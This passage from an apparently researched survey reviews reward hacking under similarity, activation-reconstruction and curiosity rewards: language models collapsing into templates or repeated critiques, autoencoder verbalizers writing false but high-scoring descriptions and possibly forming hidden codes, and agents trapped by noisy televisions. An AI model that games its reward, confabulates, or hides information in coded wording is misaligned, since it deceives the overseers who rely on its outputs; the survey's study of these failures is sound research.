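The reported curves also leave room for doubt. An exact copy earns 1, but the reward for copying levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8, so many of the copies must have contained errors. On the sentiment-reversal task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the outputs lost almost all their variety. That could mean GPT-2 had found a template. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic or templated answers could exploit the reward, but the experiment did not test for this.

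Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, did see their outputs collapse into a template. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. A post's reward depended on its similarity to past posts y′ that had done well:

r(y) = max over y′ of cos(f(y), f(y′)) · w(y′)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many reposts, replies and likes the past post received compared with its author's usual level.

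For about 80 steps the model wrote varied posts. After step 100, all eight posts it wrote for an article were identical and consisted of little more than the article's title and a link. The training method helps explain why the model kept writing posts like this. It makes each post more or less probable depending on how its reward compares with the average of the eight. When all eight posts are identical, each reward equals the average, so the posts' probabilities don't change.

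Krishnan and Evans call this reward hacking. But they report rewards for one batch from when the posts were varied and one from when they were becoming alike, and both average 0.36. If those batches are typical, the posts became less varied without earning more reward. The reward also included penalties for bad posts, which may have made a bland post the safest choice.

Each fix led to a new problem. After Krishnan and Evans penalised similar posts within a batch, the model began repeating phrases within a single post. When several penalties added up to more than the reward for a good post, the model started reciting its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans found these failures by reading the outputs, an independent but informal check. They report that the posts were better by the end, but they left a comprehensive evaluation for later.

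### Gains where no exact answer can be checked

Headlines and critiques have no single correct wording, so they are the kind of text for which similarity rewards should be most useful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their May 2026 study begins with a short round of ordinary training on 5,000 examples. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward based on the cosine similarity s between the model's text and a reference:

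r = 0 if s ≤ τ, and r = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity that the model reaches after the first round. With τ = 0.56, for example, a similarity of 0.50 gives a reward of 0, 0.72 gives 0.36, and 0.78 gives 0.50. The threshold stops the model from learning from differences between bad answers. It does not protect against a bad answer that scores highly, because the formula keeps the order of scores above τ.

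Zhang and colleagues anticipated one form of hacking. Their encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so text that mixes them might score well, and they added a separate reward for staying in one script. They report that the model often mixed the two languages without that reward. It is less clear that mixing was a way to gain reward. In their comparison, which also rewarded BLEU, similarity was only 0.23 without the script reward and 0.62 with it. A model exploiting the encoder should have had a high similarity even without the script reward.

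Some of the improvement in similarity was real, since measures of quality that don't depend on the encoder also improved. During reinforcement learning, similarity on the translation task rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU rose from 0.40 to 0.45. For headlines, similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.64, and ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, rose from 0.22 to 0.25.

Reinforcement learning had mixed results against a harder baseline, a model that received ordinary training on all the same data. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the headlines from reinforcement learning won 51.2% of the time and the other model's won 35.1%. For translations, ordinary training won by 59.2% to 33.5%. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing ability. The translation models trained with it averaged 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, against 41.8 for those given ordinary training.

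These results support using similarity as a reward for open-ended writing and suggest that ordinary training is better when the reference translations are good. There was no human evaluation, and the optimisation was mild. On translation, the model rewarded for similarity reached a similarity of only 0.72, compared with 0.83 for the model with ordinary training, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of strong optimisation of this reward.

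*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reports a case where training went too far. Wang and colleagues trained critics, language models that read two answers to a question, write a critique and pick the better answer. With only two options, a critic can pick correctly for bad reasons. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a flawed critique for about a quarter of their correct picks. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that resemble those written by people.

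GPT-5 mini, a language model, measured this similarity by extracting the main points from both critiques and comparing them, not by computing an embedding cosine. Recall and precision still mean much the same as in BERTScore, and recall failed in the way expected from the formula. Critics rewarded for recall wrote too many critiques. Their training reward rose while their results on separate benchmarks got worse.

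Recall had looked like the best choice beforehand. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and tested how often each measure agreed with the labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, recall over all the points raised agreed 94% of the time and F1 86%. That gap is only four critiques. Even a large and reliable gap would not have revealed the problem, because none of the 49 critiques came from a critic trained on recall.

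Switching to F1 delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. After enough training, the critics began repeating identical critiques. The reward for similarity kept rising while the reward for picking the right answer fell, which gave the researchers an independent sign of hacking. Those runs also used a second network to estimate the similarity reward where no human critique existed, and this may have contributed to the problem. Wang and colleagues then instructed the language model that compares critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

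The F1 similarity reward worked over a shorter run. Wang and colleagues trained two critics, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, once with this reward and once with a reward only for correct picks, then tested both versions on held-out human preferences. From about step 70 until the end of the run, the critics trained with the similarity reward did better. They earned reward for resembling a human critique only when they also picked the right answer.

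## Text rewarded for reproducing a language model's activations

A natural language autoencoder also trains on a reward for text, but it needs no reference answer. One network describes a language model's activations in words, a second network tries to rebuild the activations from that description, and the first is rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction is. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The method is meant to show people what a model represents internally but doesn't write down, so a false description that scores well would mislead them.

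### The round trip

The target model, whose weights are frozen, reads a text. Its activations at one layer and one token form a list of numbers h. The verbalizer, which is the policy here, receives h in the place where it would normally receive a token's embedding, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only z and outputs an estimate of h. The verbalizer's reward is

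r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every h to length 1. If the estimate AR(z) also has length 1, the reward equals 2·cos(h, AR(z)) − 2, so it is a cosine similarity reward in another form. For example, a cosine of 0.96 gives a reward of −0.08.

Raw errors are hard to compare across models, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

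Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.40 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.12, the FVE is 0.7; with exact reconstruction it would be 1.

While the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, the reconstructor that supplies its reward trains to predict h from the verbalizer's descriptions. The reconstructor therefore learns to decode whatever wording the verbalizer uses, whereas a generator trained on CLIP has to exploit faults in a fixed network.

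### Keeping the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some of their early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE rose.

They responded by first training both networks on summaries written by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model represents. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

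After this start, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions had improved too, using five tests where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose on all five for all three models, though some gains were small. For example, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

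Writing quality, however, fell steadily during training. Informal experiments suggest that this was partly because the reward used the logarithm of the error. Removing the logarithm gave substantially better writing at the same FVE. The verbalizers also made many false claims about the text that the target model had read, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, when the target model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions.

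A description could also earn a good score just by restating the text, which a person can already read, but evidence suggests that the descriptions do more. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three versions of the same base model read identical text, an unchanged verbalizer described their activations differently, which restating the text can't explain. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to make judgments such as a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

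### Looking for hidden codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a code, for example by using the choice between two synonyms to signal something about the activation h. The description would look ordinary to a person. Rewording it should destroy the code, so FVE should drop sharply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions lowered FVE a lot, as did cutting the description to two or three sentences. But both changes remove information, so one would expect a large drop even if the descriptions contained no hidden code.

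These tests are good evidence against codes in wording or order, but they would miss a code made of false statements, because a text translated into French keeps its false names. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in a small artificial setting. The texts came from templates with slots, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false slot values. One code used a slot that the target model had not yet read when the activation was taken, so the activation could not have contained the slot's true value.

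To show that these were private conventions, Dingeto measured how often changing a slot's value noticeably worsened the reconstruction, first with the original reconstructor and then with a second one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. For the slots carrying codes, the rate fell from 53–89% with the original to 8–23% with the second. Changing true claims still worsened the reconstruction, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

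### Starting from false descriptions

The summaries Claude writes at the start are guesses. Two researchers tested how much these guesses matter and posted their results on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They trained several systems on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, changing only what Claude wrote.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the first stage, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to each description. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed it completely, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information about h. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries as metaphors, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps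 and 0.6% after 200.

In one version, Claude was told to write only false statements. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each trained verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new texts were true.

| Summaries used at the start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
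|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second system reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made the second system very slightly more truthful. During training, the normal system lost almost two thirds of its plausible claims while its FVE kept rising.

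The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a study of another small model's verbalizer, had found that removing the final paragraph, which describes the last token, damaged reconstruction far more than removing the first two. The two researchers also trained a system on that paragraph alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

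The other explanation is that the false claims depend on the kind of text. If Claude invents different falsehoods for a text about textiles than for one about exercise, the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which kind of text. This is the same weakness that lets many images share one embedding, except that here the reconstructor adapts to the false descriptions.

Before reinforcement learning in the same experiment, the reconstructor already reached an FVE of 0.61 from Claude's ordinary summaries, although Claude had never seen an activation. Much of what the score measures can evidently be guessed from the text alone.

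The study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic had used for the same model. Larger systems seem to be more accurate. According to the two researchers' account of Anthropic's results, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details, though its FVE was only 0.61. The comparison is rough because different judges graded the claims, but it shows that FVE is a poor guide to which of two systems is more truthful.

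### Better reconstruction, more false claims

The rate of false claims stayed flat in Anthropic's runs but rose in the Qwen run. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and also saw the rate rise. They combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. This correlation is weak evidence of a link because both rose during training.

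The text did not support 76% to 93% of the claims from the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. This measure is strict because a correct statement about the target model's predictions might still count as unsupported.

The descriptions became more informative overall, even as fewer of their individual claims could be trusted. Lek and colleagues had a separate language model answer questions using only a description, including questions where knowing the topic doesn't help, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent it to Alice. The descriptions got better at distinguishing such cases.

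Long training can also make the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked results on several tests over 500 training steps. All improved in the first 100 steps, but then the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving. They suggest that training replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that raises the reward more.

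### Repairing the reward

The most direct fix is to reward true claims. One researcher on the forum LessWrong added to the reward the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the source text. A description that mentions "Jake" and "17" scores 0.5 if the text contains only "Jake". Over 800 further training steps on a model with 27 billion parameters, this share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, and FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. A panel of language models chose the new system's descriptions 84% of the time, compared with 55% for descriptions produced after ordinary reconstruction training.

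The check only looks for exact matches, so a description can pass even if it puts Jake in the wrong role. A verbalizer could also raise the share by naming only the few things it is most likely to get right. The steady FVE suggests that little information was lost, but the result comes from one run on one model.

Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge to reward verifiably true claims and penalise false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. They therefore used the judge only for a final 50 steps. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear downside was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

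Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but an independent check found no more such claims than before. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. Dingeto's remedy keeps the reward unchanged and trains the target model so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read.

Lek and colleagues changed what reconstruction measures. With the ordinary reward, the best estimate for a description is the average direction of all the activations it could apply to. If μ is the average of those activations, the lowest achievable error is

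2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose h is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The error is 2, the same as with no description, so true and useful information adds nothing to the reward.

The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of h along with the description, and rewards the verbalizer according to how well the reconstructor removes the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right". In the table, the judge counts a claim as unsupported if the source text contradicts or doesn't support it.

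| Target model, in runs by Lek and colleagues | Unsupported claims, ordinary reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, ordinary reward | Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions stayed about as useful, but most of their claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, which makes it hard to credit the reward alone.

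*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recover the source text from an activation h instead of reconstructing the activation. The network earns reward when a language model can use the recovered text to answer questions about the original, and when names and numbers match. Recovery improved considerably, but the outputs became repetitive. With a Mistral model, the share of outputs in which at least half the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.3% to 56% over four rounds, while the content scores kept rising. The approach also gives up part of the original aim, because it rewards recovering the model's input rather than how the model interpreted it.

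### Exploitation or indifference

Garbled text with a rising FVE is reward hacking by any definition, but the readable, false descriptions are harder to classify. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction only tests whether a description identifies an activation. Their example is a description that makes two claims about an activation. One is that apologetic words such as "unfortunately" trigger it, and the other is that it reflects a choice by the model to break bad news gently. The claim about words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the claim about the model's choice, or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose, would barely change the score.

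Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text rather than whether it is true. True claims would then matter most only because they tend to be closest. The deletion results are noisy. They also cover only claims about the text, so they don't show whether the same pattern holds for claims about the model's thinking.

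Whether this counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on the goal. If the goal is true claims, the normal Qwen system did hack its reward, because it fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues' results suggest that training succeeded if the goal is for a reader to learn as much as possible about the activation.

The definition covers both rewards that score false claims higher than true ones and rewards that score them equally, but the two cases need different fixes. A small added bonus for true claims should be enough if the scores are equal. If false claims score higher, the bonus has to outweigh that advantage, and training will keep pushing the verbalizer to find ways around it.

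Editing finished descriptions can't distinguish indifference to truth from dependence on falsehood. Dingeto changed single claims in descriptions from Anthropic's released Qwen verbalizer and found that only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. That suggests indifference, although the test misses many claims that do matter. The researcher on LessWrong swapped all the names, numbers and quotations at once, and FVE fell by 0.22 on average, even though roughly 90% of these specifics were false. But the swap probably also changed the quoted last word, and a reconstructor trained on one set of false names will do worse with any other set, so the drop doesn't show that false specifics work better than true ones.

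A more informative test would be to train the pair again, requiring the text to be true, and check whether FVE falls. The existing results mostly suggest that FVE doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Tripling the share of correct names did not lower FVE, and starting from falsehoods did not raise it. The first result needs a control, since 800 more steps of ordinary training might have raised FVE further.

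Indifference to truth alone doesn't easily explain why false claims became more common in the open models. One possible explanation is that specific claims earn more reward. Naming a particular Joseon king narrows down the activation more than "a king of the Joseon dynasty" does, even if it is the wrong king. Specific claims are also false more often, so rewarding detail would produce more false claims without rewarding falsehood itself. This would also explain why the descriptions became vaguer when Bazzani and Mossing used a judge to penalise false claims.

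None of these tests can check claims about what the model is thinking, because no source text can confirm them. Changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour can help. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They edited the description of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, which shows that the activation influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld note that the result would be the same whether the activation holds a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or just a leaning towards even numbers.

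## Novelty rewards and unpredictable noise

The rewards in the previous sections failed because a network scored bad outputs as highly as good ones, or higher. A prediction-error reward can fail even when it measures the error perfectly. It rewards an agent for finding things that a network predicts badly, on the assumption that they are new to the agent. But some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them, so the agent can keep earning reward by returning to them.

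### Why agents get a reward for novelty

Many tasks give ordinary rewards so rarely that a reinforcement learning agent may never reach one by chance, which leaves it nothing to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* notes that DQN, an early and influential method for learning Atari games, scored 0% of the human average on this game.

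*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model, which predicts the agent's next observation. Schmidhuber's earlier version of the system rewarded the controller whenever a prediction was wrong. The 1991 paper already notes that under this scheme the controller will concentrate on any random parts of the environment, because the world model keeps predicting them incorrectly.

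Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, revived the idea of rewarding prediction errors for agents that see the world as images. They illustrate the flaw in rewarding errors in predicted pixels with an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be in the next frame, so the agent would keep watching the leaves.

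They addressed this by predicting an embedding that leaves such things out. They trained the encoder f on a separate task, in which a small network predicts the agent's action a from the embeddings of the observations before and after it, f(s) and f(s′). Moving leaves don't help predict the action, so this training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The reward is the usual prediction error, computed on these embeddings.

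Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the game Doom. In the hardest version, the shortest route to the goal took about 350 steps. Agents without a curiosity reward never reached the goal, nor did agents rewarded for errors in predicted pixels. Agents that used the embedding learned to reach it every time in 66% of runs, which probably means two runs out of three. In an easier version, the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. Agents that used the embedding still got a perfect score, while those that used pixels did much worse than they had without the noise.

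The reward can also run out too early. An agent trained only on curiosity in the first level of Super Mario Bros. covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training. After more curiosity training there, the average fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past a hard spot and already predicted everything before it well, so it had almost no reward left and its behaviour slowly deteriorated.

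### The part of the error that learning cannot remove

Let y be the embedding of what actually happens next, μ its average over all the outcomes that could follow, and p the network's prediction. Then

E‖p − y‖² = ‖p − μ‖² + E‖y − μ‖²

The cross term, 2(p − μ) · E(μ − y), is zero because the mean of y is μ. The first term on the right measures how far the network's prediction is from the best possible one, and learning can bring it to zero. The second term is the variance of the outcome (the noise), which learning can't reduce because it doesn't depend on p.

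Only the first term has anything to do with novelty, but the reward pays out both.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes a grid world where the lowest achievable prediction error can be calculated exactly. In half of the grid, the agent sees 200 binary pixels that take new random values at every visit, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is 200 × 0.25 = 50 and the error is √50, or about 7.07. A network that guessed only zeros and ones would get about 100 pixels wrong, for an error of about 10. Learning can therefore lower the error from about 10 to 7.07, but no further.

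Suppose a picture of fixed pixels gives no reward once the network has learned it, while the random pixels give a reward of 7.07 at every step. Agents usually discount later rewards. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, watching the random pixels forever is worth 7.07 / (1 − 0.99) = 707. If a designer scaled this reward down to 1% and added a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, watching the random pixels forever would still be worth about seven times as much as reaching the goal once.

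Burda and colleagues point out that a non-random outcome also stays unpredictable if the network is too small, learns badly or lacks the relevant information. For example, a network that is never shown an opponent's hand will keep making errors in predicting the opponent's next card, although the order of the cards was fixed before the game began.

### A television in the maze

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent sits in front of a screen of static. Burda and colleagues built the experiment in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, because their games, most of them nearly deterministic, had not shown the problem. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other ordinary reward.

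Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received the prediction-error reward usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

Learning became drastically slower, both with an encoder trained like the one in the Doom maze and with a random, untrained encoder. In long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, but the paper's learning curves normally average only three runs, too few to estimate how often this happens. A plausible reason some agents succeed is that a policy in training still acts partly at random, so it sometimes leaves the television, and once it has found the goal a few times, the goal reward starts to affect learning too.

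An agent's attraction to unpredictable events can also help the designer by accident. OpenAI reports that an agent trained only on curiosity played the game Bowling better than agents trained on a version of the game's score. The researchers think the agent was drawn to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike.

### A correct measurement of the wrong quantity

When CLIP gives a patch of static a high score for "starfish", the score is wrong, and a person can see that by looking at the picture. In the television example, the reward correctly measures the network's error in predicting the next channel, which a person couldn't have predicted either. The mistake is the designer's choice of prediction error to measure how much the agent has left to learn, since it also counts what nobody can learn.

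This makes several of the usual checks useless. A second network with a different design exposed nonsense that had passed as a paraphrase, but a second predictor would have the same error of 7.07 on random pixels. Training the network to resist small changes to its input wouldn't help either. Burda and colleagues observe that even a perfect predictor would have some error left, which depends only on how random each outcome is, so the agent would seek the most random outcomes available. A better network may make noise relatively more rewarding, because it removes the reward for everything that can be learned.

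### When the agent holds the remote control

Pathak and colleagues designed their encoder to leave out irrelevant noise, and it did so when the noise was a fixed patch of static. It fails when the agent can change the channel on a television. The encoder learns to keep whatever helps identify the agent's last action, and if one action changes the channel, a changed picture is the best available sign that the agent took it. Because the encoder embeds each observation separately, the change can show up only if different pictures get different embeddings. The next embedding then depends on which random picture comes up.

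The method removes noise that the agent doesn't cause, but its encoder doesn't distinguish noise that the agent can switch on from things the agent controls.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, confirmed this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with grey copies of a random photograph. Agents with the action-based encoder did well without this action but badly when it was available.

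The Atari game Bank Heist also contains an unintended trap. The player drives a car through a maze and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on curiosity learned to drive in and out of the maze endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions were also hard to predict.

The agent's game score rose because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the maze the car covered, which fell sharply when the score rose. Using the game score as the independent check would have made the agent appear to be exploring well.

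### Random network distillation

A different approach removes the randomness from the question that the network has to answer. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network f that has random weights and never trains. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output for the observations that the agent meets, and the reward is the remaining error:

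r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Both networks receive the observation s′ after it has occurred, so neither has to predict the future, and f always gives the same output for the same s′. The variance term is therefore zero. Because both networks have the same design, f̂ could in principle match f exactly, which also rules out error from a network that is too small. The remaining error is mostly on observations unlike those f̂ has trained on, which is close to what a designer means by novelty.

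In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on this reward alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level, and one run found 21. With the game's own score added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues report that no earlier method had beaten the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

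OpenAI described the method as immune to the noisy-TV problem. That is true for a television with a few channels, because f̂ soon learns all of them, but not for one that keeps showing new pictures. A display of 200 binary pixels can form 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰, so the agent will in practice never see the same one twice, and f̂ has a new output to learn each time. In the two games with random photographs, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the television also trapped agents trained with random network distillation. They attributed this to the large number of new images.

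A strong enough learner could escape this by learning f itself. It would then make no errors on any picture, but it would also make none in unvisited rooms, so the reward would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested this possibility on images of handwritten digits. The error on a digit depended on how many examples of it the network had trained on, so ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. The method needs the learner to fail on unfamiliar inputs, which include random pictures.

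How fast the reward fades is also hard to control. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that f̂'s error, unlike a visit count, has no natural unit, and that its decline over repeated visits depends on the details of f̂'s training.

### Paying for a fall in the error

Schmidhuber's own remedy rewarded improvement in the predictions. A random screen keeps producing errors, but the errors stop shrinking, so they stop earning reward. The 1991 system used an additional network to learn how large an error to expect in each situation, and the controller earned reward when the expected error fell. In a world with 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the world model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

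A simpler version compares the error on one observation before and after the network trains on it:

r = e_before − e_after

This has a weakness that a short calculation brings out. Suppose each training step moves the prediction p a fraction α of the way towards the outcome y. The error on that same outcome then falls from ‖y − p‖ to (1 − α)‖y − p‖, so the reward is

r = α‖y − p‖

This is the old reward multiplied by a constant. With α = 0.1, the agent would receive about 0.7 per visit from the random pixels indefinitely, although the network learns nothing that helps it predict the next picture. Real training usually blends the latest example with many earlier ones, which should weaken this effect. Measuring the second error on a fresh outcome would remove the effect, but the agent would have to return to the same situation and repeat the same action.

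Measuring improvement well also takes a lot of computation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it, and Burda and colleagues said they tried another approach because of the computation required.

### Subtracting the expected noise

If a network can learn how unpredictable each outcome is, the reward can leave that part out. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave their predictor two outputs for each of the D numbers in an observation, a predicted value ŝ′ and a predicted variance v. The reward is

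r = (1/D) Σ_j [ (s′_j − ŝ′_j)² − η v_j ]

To learn v, the network minimises this loss for each number, where e is the prediction error:

e² / (2v) + (λ/2) log v

A large v makes the first part small and the second part large. With λ = 1, the best compromise is v equal to the average of e². For a random binary pixel, e² is 0.25, so v settles at 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero.

In simple worlds made of four or six rooms, one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for the plain error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while agents given the new reward were barely affected. The new reward also did best of the four methods in the two games with random photographs, but without the photographs, random network distillation and the action-based encoder explored better. The comparison slightly disadvantages the new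 reward because it worked on raw pixels, which are a weak basis for curiosity. In Bank Heist, Mavor-Parker and colleagues combined the new reward with the action-based encoder. The car stayed out of the trap and covered more of the maze, but scored fewer points.

However, v follows the average error whatever its cause. If the network learns that its errors in a new room are large before it learns to predict the room, the subtraction cancels the reward for exploring it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from learnable error, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where exploration most depends on them.

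In the two games they also set η to 2. A random pixel then earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 by the formula, so the television reduces the agent's reward instead of leaving it unchanged. This penalty helps keep the agent away from the television, but it would also keep the agent away from random events that matter.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang's method, from April 2026, also subtracts an estimate of the noise. They start from the total improvement in predictions over everything the agent has seen so far. Adding this up over a whole training run, most terms cancel in pairs, and each observation contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network c, the critic, learns to estimate it:

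r = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

At each step, the world model predicts the outcome, trains on it, and then recomputes its error on that same outcome. The critic trains to predict this second error. Estimating the size of an error is easier than predicting 200 pixels, and the critic came within 5% of the true value of 7.07 on the random cells after 400 steps.

The test used a 30 × 30 grid. The 450 cells on one side each show a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the 450 on the other side show random patterns. The agent starts on the random side, next to the border, and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's error on the fixed patterns after those steps, where zero would mean it had learned them all.

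| Reward in the grid of Bhaskara and Wang | Final error on the fixed patterns, mean of five runs |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
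| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 |

With plain prediction error as the reward, the world model had learned nothing useful about the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, because a model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would also have an error of 7.07 on them. If the random walk is the base policy, this result meets Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, since optimising the reward produced a much worse world model than moving at random.

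The two rows for random network distillation differ only in the networks' input. With pixels as input, the networks received a new image at every visit to the random side. Switching the input to position removed the trap, because the same 900 inputs kept recurring. Using position works only when someone knows in advance which part of an observation is worth exploring.

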